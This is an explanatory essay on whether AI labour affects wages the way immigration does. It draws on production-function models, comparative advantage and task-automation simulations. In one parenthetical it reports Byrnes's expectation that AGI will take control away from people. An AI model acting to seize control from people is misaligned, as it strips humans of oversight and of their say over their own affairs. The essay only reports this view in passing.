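# AI labour compared with more human workers: tasks, capital and consumer demand

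## What happens to wages when an economy gains workers

Economists have studied for decades what happens to wages when a country gains workers, whether through immigration, a baby boom reaching adulthood or a change in who takes paid jobs. They usually conclude that average pay may dip at first but then recovers. AI systems now do some of the work that firms would otherwise pay people to do (AI labour). If AI labour amounts to a rise in the number of workers, average pay might follow the same pattern, and public figures have started to describe AI labour as such a rise.

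The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to immigrants at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told the audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis, in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but also the problems that opponents of immigration usually cite, including lost jobs, a changed culture and doubtful political loyalty. Harari was not sure that these complaints hold for all human immigrants, but he had no such doubt about AI: "The AI immigrants will take many human jobs."

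The talk was mainly about whether the law should treat AIs as persons, and Harari offered little of the economic reasoning that line needs. If human newcomers mostly leave other people's jobs and pay intact, some mechanism must explain why, and we have to know what it is before we can say whether AI would stop it from working.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, so a newcomer can take a job without someone else losing one. Many people assume otherwise, a mistake economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. In the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), Scott Wolla argues that this fallacy underlies fears of both machines and immigrants, and he gives much the same reply to both. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, yet total employment did not fall, because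 mechanisation freed farm workers for factories and offices, and consumers kept wanting new things.

Wolla's reply about immigrants is based on what textbooks call the circular flow. Households sell their labour to businesses for wages, then spend the wages on goods and services that businesses hire people to produce. A new worker both supplies labour and spends wages, so the demand for labour grows along with the supply.

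Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output, including what firms spend on new buildings and machines. The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar of income that the recipient spends on consumption. A worker who earns an extra dollar and spends 90 cents of it has an MPC of 0.9. The worker saves the other 10 cents, which add to aggregate demand only if somebody borrows or invests them.

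All this concerns the number of jobs, not what they pay. Wolla allows that if wages are too high for everyone who wants work to find it, either wages fall or productivity rises until employers want to hire them all. A person can therefore reject the lump-of-labour fallacy and still expect more workers to mean lower pay.

### Fifteen per cent more workers

To see what happens to pay, economists usually start from a production function, an equation that links an economy's output to what goes into it. A common one is

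Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, and K is physical capital, meaning the equipment, buildings and infrastructure that firms use. The exponents reflect how national income is divided between labour and capital. The labour share is the part that goes to wages and other pay for work, and US estimates are close to two thirds. George Borjas (2009) uses about 70% in *The Analytics of the Wage Effect of Immigration*, and Michael Ben-Gad (2017) uses 65% in *Employment and Wage Impacts of Immigration*, a theory chapter for the US National Academies.

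Doubling both capital and workers doubles output, because the exponents add up to one. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Doubling the workers alone raises output by only 59%, because twice as many people share the same machines.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market it equals the wage: a firm keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more than the wage costs, and it stops when the two are equal. The same logic sets the return to capital, which is what an owner earns on each unit of it. For the equation above, the wage w and the return r are

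w = (2/3) (K/L)^(1/3)

r = (1/3) (L/K)^(2/3)

Only the ratio of capital to workers appears in either formula. The size of the economy drops out.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and its workforce grows by 15%. This is a very large inflow, roughly on the scale of Israel's in the 1990s.

| | Before | 15% more workers, same capital | 15% more of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 115 | 115 |
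| Capital | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Output | 100 | 109.8 | 115 |
| Wage per worker | 0.667 | 0.636 (down 4.6%) | 0.667 |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.333 | 0.366 (up 9.8%) | 0.333 |

The new workers in the middle column are as skilled and hard-working as everyone else. Pay falls because each worker now has 13% less capital to work with. This shortage also raises the return on capital by almost a tenth, so firms invest more and wages start to recover. The wage is only 2.2% below its original level once firms have added 7.5% to the capital stock, and it returns to that level once they have added the full 15%.

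The capital lag is the time between a rise in labour and the building of the capital it needs. The equation does not specify its length. Ben-Gad notes that the adjustment could be very short if firms anticipate the inflow and build capital before it arrives.

The full recovery is partly a matter of definition, though. Borjas defines the long run as the state in which the return to capital is back at its old level. Under constant returns to scale, the ratio of capital to workers must then be back at its old level too, and so must the wage. The model therefore shows where wages end up if investment keeps coming at the old rate of return, but not whether it will. That depends on savers, builders and foreign lenders.

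Until capital catches up, its owners gain and the original workers lose. In the example, the original 100 workers together earn 3.0 units less, while the owners of capital earn 3.3 units more. The difference, about 0.2% of the original output, is the immigration surplus, the net gain to the people who were there first. Ben-Gad calculates that for a 1% rise in the US workforce, the shift from wages to capital income is nearly 200 times as large as the surplus. This shift matters because the richest households get a far larger share of their income from capital than the poorest do. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, people would gain as owners what they lost as workers. Once capital has caught up, the transfer and the surplus both end. The economy is then larger but otherwise the same, and the newcomers have neither helped nor harmed the original population.

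### Workers who differ

So far we have treated all workers as identical, but they differ, and much of the argument over immigration is about those differences. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. An immigrant bricklayer is a substitute for a native bricklayer but a complement to an electrician, because when bricklaying is cheaper, more houses are built and need wiring. Wolla describes a similar case in American construction, where immigrant labour has lowered costs and raised the demand for contractors, plumbers and managers, most of them born in the country.

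In the extreme case of complementary tasks, one task limits total output however much of the others gets done. For example, a building site may have plenty of bricklayers but only one inspector, who must sign off each house. Inspection is then a bottleneck task, and whoever can do it is in a strong bargaining position.

The blog essay *Borjas, Wages, and Immigration* reproduces a table from Borjas's labour economics textbook in which immigration lowers native workers' pay by 3.4% on average before capital adjusts. Afterwards the average effect is zero, but the effects still differ by education. Natives who never finished high school lose 8.2% at first and 4.8% in the long run, while those with a college degree lose 3.9% at first and 0.5% in the long run. Natives who stopped at a high school diploma eventually gain 1.2%, and those who began college without finishing gain 0.7%, though both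 groups lose between 2% and 3% before capital adjusts.

The long-run effect on the average wage is exactly zero because constant returns and full capital adjustment always produce that result. The long-run figures for separate groups are more informative because they show whose wages rise and whose fall. Native dropouts face the most direct competition, and no amount of investment fully offsets its effect on their wages.

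Evidence from actual economies points broadly the same way. *New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration*, published by the National Academies with their large 2016 review of American immigration, quotes the economist Francine Blau, who chaired the panel, as finding "little to no negative effects" on native workers' overall wages and employment in the long term. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expected the surge in immigration after 2021 to add 2.4% to the country's output in dollar terms over 2024–2034. It also expected the surge to raise total pay but lower average pay per hour, partly because many of the newcomers take low-paid jobs, which reduces the average even if nobody else's pay changes. TIME reported that the CBO expected the effect on average wages to shrink after 2027 but not quite disappear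 by 2034.

### What the reassuring story assumes

The story rests on three assumptions, which are easy to overlook because human newcomers come close to meeting all of them.

The simple equation has only one kind of labour in it, so it assumes that newcomers can go wherever workers are needed. People are not quite that flexible, but an immigrant who starts in a kitchen may end up driving a lorry or running a shop. A new group's task coverage is the share and kinds of work it can do. AI's coverage is odd by human standards. Teddy Tawil points out in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that even people who expect AI to replace a large part of office work think construction workers, judges and therapists are probably safe for now. Therapy, like care, teaching and hospitality, is relational work, which means that its value depends partly on a person doing it. It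 isn't obvious whether uneven coverage is better or worse for wages, because it concentrates the competition on some workers but may leave others with the bottleneck tasks that limit output.

The story also depends on investment to equip the newcomers. Human workers need desks, vans, a share of a factory or other equipment that makes them more productive. AI labour first needs compute, the chips, data centres and electric power without which it cannot exist. Because compute is itself physical capital, investment can go towards either equipping workers or creating more of them. Firms don't face this choice with immigrants, whose arrival doesn't draw on their capital budgets.

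Another assumption is that newcomers spend their pay, but this matters less than the circular flow suggests, at least in the short run. Ben-Gad explains that in the one-good model, newcomers' consumption does not raise the demand for labour until capital adjusts, because that demand depends on what the economy can produce. In the long run, their spending can matter a lot. Borjas builds a second model, with one home-made good and one import, in which the workforce and the number of customers for the home-made good can grow at different rates. The long-run effect on wages is still zero if both grow by the same percentage, but if the number of customers grows more slowly, wages stay permanently lower, even after capital has fully adjusted.

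Borjas's formula gives the size of that loss. If the workforce grows by 10% but the customer base grows by only 8%, the wage falls by about 1.2% relative to the price of imports, assuming that labour receives 70% of income and a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%. AI systems aren't paid wages and don't buy consumer goods. The income they generate goes to the people and firms that own them, who may spend a smaller share of each extra dollar than a newly hired worker would, or may invest more of it.

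### A live dispute

Economists disagree about how far any of this carries over to AI. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published forecasts from a panel of 16 economists in Jason Furman's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by the panellist Bharat Chandar, describes the results. Of the 15 who answered on jobs, five expected AI to cause a net loss, eight expected no change and two expected net growth. Everyone on the panel thought AI would raise productivity.

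The five who expected losses were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers. The same five also thought that AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them. Chandar warns against treating this as a clean split over substitutes and complements. The question had no time horizon, and Chandar was thinking of about 50 years. It was also unclear whether "job loss" meant that people can't find work or that they no longer want it. Chandar mostly expects the latter, because as AI makes goods cheaper and more households live partly on income from capital, fewer people will need a job to live decently, and some will stop working. Someone who expects work to become scarce and pay to collapse could have given the same answer.

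Other attempts to measure expert opinion have found a similar spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and AI experts, opens by noting "widespread disagreement". Tawil traces much of this disagreement to differing views on how fast AI will improve and spread through firms, and how many new jobs it will create as it does. Anton Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled what these differences would imply for the United States by 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. If AI changes little, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. If AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, output grows by 15% a year, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

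In July 2026 a group of economists issued a joint statement, "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI could displace jobs on a large scale but said it could also greatly raise living standards. Fortune (2026) observed that the signatories were asking for better ways to see what is happening and admitting that they lacked them. The data so far are inconclusive. Tawil reports that Stanford researchers found a 16% fall, relative to other workers, in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* describes an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab that found no clear sign that AI had affected employment.

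## The view that AI is like any other growth in the workforce

People who expect the economy to absorb AI labour usually argue from the circular flow of income. Rob Atkinson (2025), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, argues that the money a firm saves through automation becomes higher wages, higher profits or lower prices. He says whoever receives it spends it, mostly on things that existing occupations provide, such as personal training. Atkinson thinks Americans would still want more even if AI somehow raised their incomes tenfold, to $600,000 a head.

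But Atkinson also thinks that AI won't come close to general human ability soon, if ever, and that the country would be lucky if AI doubled productivity growth to 3% a year. If AI can't do most jobs, it isn't surprising that most workers keep them. A harder test is whether wages could still hold up if machines could do everything.

The economist Philip Trammell runs that test in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Full automation here means that AI and robots can produce everything people consume without human help, and can do the work for less than people now earn for it. Trammell agrees with nearly all economists that this would greatly raise output and greatly shrink the labour share. The average wage is output multiplied by the labour share and divided by the number of workers, so it could rise or fall. Trammell doesn't predict which, but one of his models contains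 the best argument for treating AI as more people.

### Robots or equipment

Capital in this model can take two forms. It can be equipment for workers, or it can be a robot, which is itself a worker. In office work the "robot" would be an AI system, and the capital would be the compute it runs on. With E for equipment, N for the number of robots and L for the number of people, output is

Y = E^α (N + L)^(1−α)

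This is the production function from the example of 15% more workers, with α in place of 1/3 and the robots added to the headcount. Robots and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm doesn't care which it gets. Trammell writes the cost of one robot as 1/R units of capital, which means that one unit of capital makes R robots. (Capital here is in units that already allow for its quality.)

Firms divide their capital to get the most output. One more unit of equipment adds αY/E. The same unit spent on robots adds R workers, each of whom adds (1−α)Y/(N + L). If one of these is larger, firms gain by moving capital towards it, so they stop when

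αY/E = R(1−α)Y/(N + L)

Cancelling Y and rearranging gives the equipment per worker, human or robot:

E/(N + L) = α/(1−α) × 1/R

When α is 1/3, the first fraction is one half, so every worker ends up with equipment worth half a robot. The wage is the extra output from one more person, (1−α)(E/(N + L))^α. Substituting the equipment per worker into this gives

w = (α/R)^α (1−α)^(1−α)

The wage no longer depends on the total amount of capital or the number of robots. Once firms have begun to build robots, a richer economy has more of them, each with the same equipment as before, and the wage doesn't change. The same thing happens when a population grows and investment keeps pace with it. Trammell's natural benchmark is therefore that full robotics raises output without changing wages.

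In the economy of 100 workers and 100 units of capital, the wage is 0.667. If the capital stock grows to 400 units and each robot takes 2 units of capital to build, firms put 200 units into 100 robots and the other 200 into equipment. The economy then has 200 workers, human and robot, with one unit of equipment each. Output has doubled, and the wage is still 0.667. The original workers would earn the same if 100 immigrants had come instead and firms had equipped them the same way.

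The immigrants would earn 66.7 units in wages, whereas the same amount goes to the owners of the robots. With robots, the share of income that people earn by working falls from two thirds to one third, although nobody's pay has been cut.

### What a robot would have to cost

The result above depends on the price of 2 units. Here is the same economy at other prices, with 400 units of capital each time.

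| Cost of a robot (units of capital) | Robots | Equipment per worker | Output | Wage | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 2 | 168 | 0.840 (up 26%) | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.667 (no change) | 33% |
| 1 | 233 | 0.5 | 265 | 0.529 (down 21%) | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1,033 | 0.125 | 567 | 0.333 (down 50%) | 6% |

Wages end up higher than today only if a robot costs more than twice as much as the equipment a worker uses today. If robots are cheaper than that, the economy is much bigger, but firms would rather add another robot than give their existing workers more equipment.

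In the top row, where a robot costs 4 units, firms don't build any robots until each person has 2 units of equipment. The whole 26% rise in wages comes before the first robot, and wages then stop rising. With 400 units of capital and no robots, the wage would be 1.058, higher than in any row of the table. Robots therefore never raise wages in this model, but cap them at a level set by the price of a robot.

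In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. Investment has raised wages in the past by adding hammers, but investment in robots adds hands as well.

A defender of the view can fairly reply that nobody would invest 400 units in a world without robots, because the return on capital would have fallen by 60% by then and savers would have stopped investing long before. With robots at 2 units each, the return stays at its old level however much people invest. But the same objection applies to the top row, where wages rise only if savers accept a return 37% below today's or if technology makes all kinds of capital cheaper. Trammell allows for cheaper capital. If equipment and robots improve at the same pace, a robot can stay expensive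 relative to equipment indefinitely.

We can roughly estimate the break-even price in dollars. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, valued private nonresidential capital in the United States at $35.9 trillion at the end of 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *All Employees, Total Private*, counted 134.6 million private-sector employees that year. That is about $267,000 of capital per employee, so a human-equivalent robot would have to cost more than about $533,000 for wages to end up higher. This estimate is sensitive to α. At the 42% capital share for 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* series, the break-even price is only about $367,000.

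The comparison with ordinary workforce growth requires AI workers and equipment to get cheaper together, but for work on a computer, AI is getting cheaper much faster. According to *Economic impact of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI found that electricity, computing and batteries never became cheaper that fast. However, doing well on tests isn't the same as doing a job, and robots that work with their hands also need bodies, whose price isn't falling at this rate.

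### Crowding and complementarity

The argument so far assumes that people and robots are interchangeable and that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell also works out what happens when either assumption changes. Machines might be able to produce everything by themselves while people still add something a little different, which would make the two gross substitutes but not perfect ones. Returns to scale might be decreasing, because land and minerals run short, or increasing, because a larger economy can specialise more.

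His results are below, for an economy with abundant capital and no further improvement in the technology that makes people productive.

| | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The robot model belongs in the "unclear" cell for constant returns, where the effect on pay depends on what a robot costs. In the cell to its left, even a little complementarity raises pay. Trammell's example is Y = (√K + √L)². If 100 people work with 100 units of capital, each earns 2. With 100 times as much capital, each earns 11, even though the labour share drops from 50% to 9%, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean that workers are paid less.

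Under decreasing returns, adding robots lowers human wages. If output is the square root of the total number of human and robot workers, multiplying that number by 100 cuts the wage to a tenth of its previous level.

Trammell thinks a lot of popular worry unknowingly assumes decreasing returns. People ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage when a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so power companies could charge a lot for it. The worry is sound for a single trade. Adding many robot bricklayers lowers bricklayers' pay, just as adding many human ones would, because more bricklayers are selling to the same builders. But the worry doesn't necessarily apply when every trade grows at once.

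Trammell considers constant returns a fair approximation, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources today. He adds that this holds only near current conditions, and an economy with many times more robots than people would be far from them.

### Capital that needs no people

Trammell has a separate warning for economists, who in his experience tend to conclude that more capital must raise wages whenever people and machines are at all complementary and returns don't decrease. That conclusion assumes that all capital is alike. Suppose instead that firms can produce things in two ways, one with capital alone and the other with capital and people together:

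Y = A × (capital used alone) + (capital used with people)^α × L^(1−α)

Firms again move capital to wherever it earns more. If A, the productivity of capital used alone, rises, firms take equipment away from people until the equipment people still have earns as much as capital used alone. If each person starts with one unit of equipment and capital earns today's return of 0.333 in both uses, quadrupling A reduces equipment per person to an eighth of a unit and halves the wage. As A keeps rising, the wage approaches zero, even though returns to scale are constant and people and capital still complement each other.

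Technology that makes people more productive can offset this downward pressure on wages. If α is 1/3, the technology has to improve half as fast as A grows to keep wages constant, and faster than that to raise them.

With AI, the high return is on capital that works without people, so investment goes there. This has no counterpart in the economics of immigration, where equipment for workers earns the high return after they arrive and investment in it restores their pay. I think this difference is a more serious problem for the comparison than crowding, because it doesn't depend on the economy running out of anything.

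### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post republished in 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

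In Smith's AI example, one gigaflop of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could run an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000, so using it on the patient gives up $1,000. The human doctor has no more valuable use for the hour, so the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI doctor's appointment would be worth five times as much.

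The argument works because compute is limited and human workers don't need any. Readers told Smith that compute would soon be too cheap for the limit to matter. He replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. In a rich enough world, people might be happy to pay $300 for a haircut.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it protects anyone's wage. Two parties who specialise and trade do better than they would without trading, but they may still not earn enough to live on. There is always a job for someone who will work for next to nothing, so what matters is the pay, which can be too low to buy food even when the principle holds.

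To illustrate with Smith's numbers, suppose firms build so much compute that they run out of $2,000 uses for a gigaflop, then $1,000 uses, until its price falls to $10. AI doctors then see patients for $10. A human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so the human doctor gets $2. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and the trade still benefits both sides.

Barnett's logic is right, so the real dispute is about the price of compute. Some evidence supports Smith. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although far more and better chips were available. As models improve, an hour on the same chip becomes more valuable. But a worker competes with the cost of having AI do the task, which is the chip's hourly rent multiplied by the hours the task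 takes. Rents have risen while the price of a given level of AI performance has plunged, so the hours needed must have fallen much faster than rents rose.

The limit on quantity may not last long either. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents built on efficient open models. The upper end of the first range exceeds the number of private-sector employees in the United States. An agent isn't equivalent to a whole worker, and demand could exceed even this supply, but compute is no longer scarce in the way that one venture capitalist's time is.

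Hiring people also has drawbacks that the textbook example leaves out. Patel suggested that firms built around AI might not hire people even where comparative advantage favoured it, because they would be slow and hard to fit into a process designed for machines. Trammell agreed. A person doing a tenth of the job could lower the speed or quality of the whole product, and the firm might pay to avoid that.

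Smith also says his argument needs a constraint that applies to AI and not to people. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need both. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or food. He thinks the difficulty of making chips may prevent this, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But in the 2026 introduction he favours laws that would stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

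Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, and that in the simplest models humans gain from capable machines for the same reason. He also thinks wages could fall to zero. The Italian case is reassuring partly because Italians still own Italy's land and resources. If foreigners could outbid them for farmland and electricity, trade might still be efficient, but Italians who owned nothing could end up poorer than before.

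### Are workers like horses?

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Smith attributes the decline to horses competing with motor vehicles for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that human workers are in a different position. Horses essentially had one job, and when it disappeared they had no other to move to.

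Albrecht defines a collapse of human labour as a state in which no spending pays for human work at any point in the supply chain. A cup of coffee, for example, would have to involve no work by a barista, roaster, lorry driver or farmer. Total demand for labour depends on how much people spend, how much of that goes to activities that employ people, and how much labour those activities use. AI can reduce the amount of labour used in many industries without bringing total demand to zero, because customers who save money on one thing spend it on another.

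Albrecht has evidence that consumer spending has shifted towards labour-intensive industries before. In 1929 Americans spent most of their consumption budget on goods, and today they spend about two thirds of it on services, where a larger share of each dollar goes to workers. The industries that buy the most software pay 67% of their value added to labour, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. The software comparison is weaker evidence than Albrecht suggests, because most of this software was a tool for employees and couldn't have done their jobs.

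To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. If the other 15% of spending goes to things such as elder care and live performance, and at least 30% of their cost is human labour, then labour still receives at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5% of all income. Both inputs are assumptions, so the sum shows what would follow if some human-intensive spending survived, and leaves open whether it would. It is also a very low floor. If the labour share is 60% today, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold before workers' total pay was back where it started. Albrecht acknowledges that 4.5% is no utopia, and stresses that a smaller share of a much larger economy can still mean higher pay.

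If demand collapses only when it reaches zero, as he defines it, then demand for farm horses had not collapsed by 1960, when three million animals were still working. Workers would have plenty to fear from a fall in demand on that scale.

A long record of absorbing new machines is also weak evidence about a machine that can do the whole job. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that the number of horses per person in England, and later the United States, held steady or rose for 600 years before 1900. Forecasts that technology would make horses redundant were repeatedly wrong before one finally proved right. Albrecht concedes that if AI became a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead firms to use AI for everything, but he doubts that AI will become one.

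### What the view needs

Investment in equipment has to keep up with investment in AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses almost the same production function as Trammell but holds ordinary capital fixed. Each addition of AI then lowers both the wage and the earnings of AI capital, except in the extreme case where people would stop working rather than accept any pay cut. Immigration has the same effect until firms add enough equipment to match. With AI, firms will add equipment only as far as the price of an AI worker makes worthwhile, so that price has to stay high relative to the price of equipment. Of all the conditions, this one looks the weakest for office work.

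Land and energy must also remain plentiful enough to keep returns to scale roughly constant, and the tools people use must improve fast enough to keep capital from shifting into production that doesn't need people. Some of these conditions are unnecessary if people keep an ability that machines lack, because even slight complementarity between people and machines then raises the average wage under constant returns.

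However, the average wage can rise even if many workers' wages fall. Trammell gives an example with two kinds of workers who can't move into each other's jobs. Machines complement the first kind and perfectly replace the second. The first kind's wages rise, while the second kind's may fall, and the second kind could be almost everyone. The view therefore depends on people being able to move into the work that gains value, as many immigrants and natives have done in the past.

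Finally, Trammell assumes that the capital stock grows large, which means the owners of AI save and invest much of what it earns. The comparison with immigrants holds only if that income returns to the economy in some form, even though AI workers have no wages to spend.

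## The view that AI labour is a manufactured good and will pull wages down

AI workers run on chips, which usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. Firms can't manufacture human workers. Many people who expect AI to lower wages start from this difference.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, points out that AI labour falls under two rules with long track records that lead to opposite predictions. When the number of workers grows, wages may dip, but people find new things worth doing and labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may jump, but firms then build more capacity and get better at production, and the price ends up lower than it began, a pattern economists call an experience curve.

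Byrnes applies both rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that together can do whatever an ambitious adult can, including founding a company. If labour always finds new uses, AGI will stay expensive and people can earn a good living working alongside it. But AGI is also manufactured, and if manufactured goods always get cheaper, it will become cheap and people who compete with it may earn too little to buy food.

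The price at any moment depends on whether firms are building AI faster than they find uses for it. While it is expensive, there is money in building more, and while it is cheap, there is money in new uses. Byrnes expects this race to continue until solar cells and factories cover the Earth, with the economy growing by far more than 100% a year. Most economists think growth like that is absurd, also on the strength of a long record. Byrnes calls this a trilemma, because nobody can consistently believe all three things, and he would give up the limit on growth. (He mainly expects AGI to take control away from people, which would make their wages beside the point.)

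The essay doesn't settle who wins the race, but Byrnes guesses from the amount of calculation a brain does that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. At that price, employers could keep finding new uses for AI labour and none for people. One of his readers noted that in an economy with 100 AIs for every person, unemployment could be 1% with every human out of work, and Byrnes agreed. Economists who invoke the lump-of-labour fallacy are right that the number of jobs can grow, but the new jobs could go to AIs.

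### Factories and roads

Barnett adds a reason to expect wages to fall even while AI still has plenty to do. AI workers can multiply as fast as firms can make the hardware they run on, and the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. But doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. A rapidly growing number of AI workers would therefore have to share roughly the existing stock of factories and roads with human workers, and each worker, human or AI, would produce less.

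The production function from the example of 15% more workers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in one year AI adds as many workers as there are people, so that the effective workforce doubles, while equipment grows by 10%. The wage depends on the cube root of equipment per worker, so it changes by a factor of

(1.1 / 2)^(1/3) = 0.82

Wages fall by 18%, although output rises by 64%. To keep wages unchanged, technology would have to make every combination of workers and equipment 22% more productive (1/0.82 = 1.22) within the same year, whereas even Atkinson hoped for no more than 3% a year.

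If the workforce doubles once, equipment growing at 10% a year catches up in a little over seven years, and the wage returns to its starting level. Wages recover the same way after immigration, but sooner. If the workforce doubles every year, equipment never catches up, and after five years the wage is 63% lower than at the start.

Barnett himself calls this version of the argument imprecise and possibly misleading, because AI would also help to build factories and do research. In the example, the shortage of equipment raises the return on it by almost half, which would give investors a strong reason to add more quickly. He thinks innovation could well outweigh the shortage and keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives.

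He is more pessimistic about the long run because he doesn't think innovation can continue forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit output, and more workers mean lower pay even if equipment keeps pace. This was normal before the Industrial Revolution, but wages could not stay below subsistence because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed pay back up. AI workers need only energy and hardware. If those cost less than keeping a person alive, wages can settle below what a person needs to survive.

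Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, not calculations from his equations. He believes the physical limits are still far away, so much of the 20-year risk presumably comes from the shortage of factories and roads, the part of the argument he trusts less. His odds cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

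### A race between automation and investment

Barnett considers machines that can do every job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages can collapse before that point, while there are still tasks that only people can do.

They divide all work into very small tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to perform them. AI masters the easy ones first. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs some of each. Capital does the automated tasks, and people do the rest. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. People remain scarce, and earn more than the capital that could replace them, as long as the first amount is larger:

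K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Each advance in automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Eventually the amount of capital per automated task equals the amount of labour per human task. The remaining human tasks then can't usefully absorb all the workers, so some return to tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. They fall even though a tenth of the work can still be done only by people, and output is impossible without it. The building inspector in the earlier example had a strong position because there was only one. If every bricklayer retrains as an inspector, inspection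 is still essential but no longer pays well.

Investment counteracts this, because more capital makes people scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows faster than the set of human-only tasks shrinks. Korinek and Suh derive a formula for the outcome when some human-only tasks always remain. With their simulation values, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and the formula gives these results.

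| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run growth of wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation raises wage growth up to a pace of 9% a year, because capital is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse. The 18% threshold is the growth rate of capital, which requires households to save 56% of output. If they saved 30%, capital would grow at 5%, and wages would collapse at any pace of automation above 5%.

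Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1% a year, wages and output both grow at about 2%, much as they have for a century. If AI learns every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the period ends. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of all work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investors have built enough capital to make people scarce. Only this case resembles immigration, because pay falls and then recovers after new investment.

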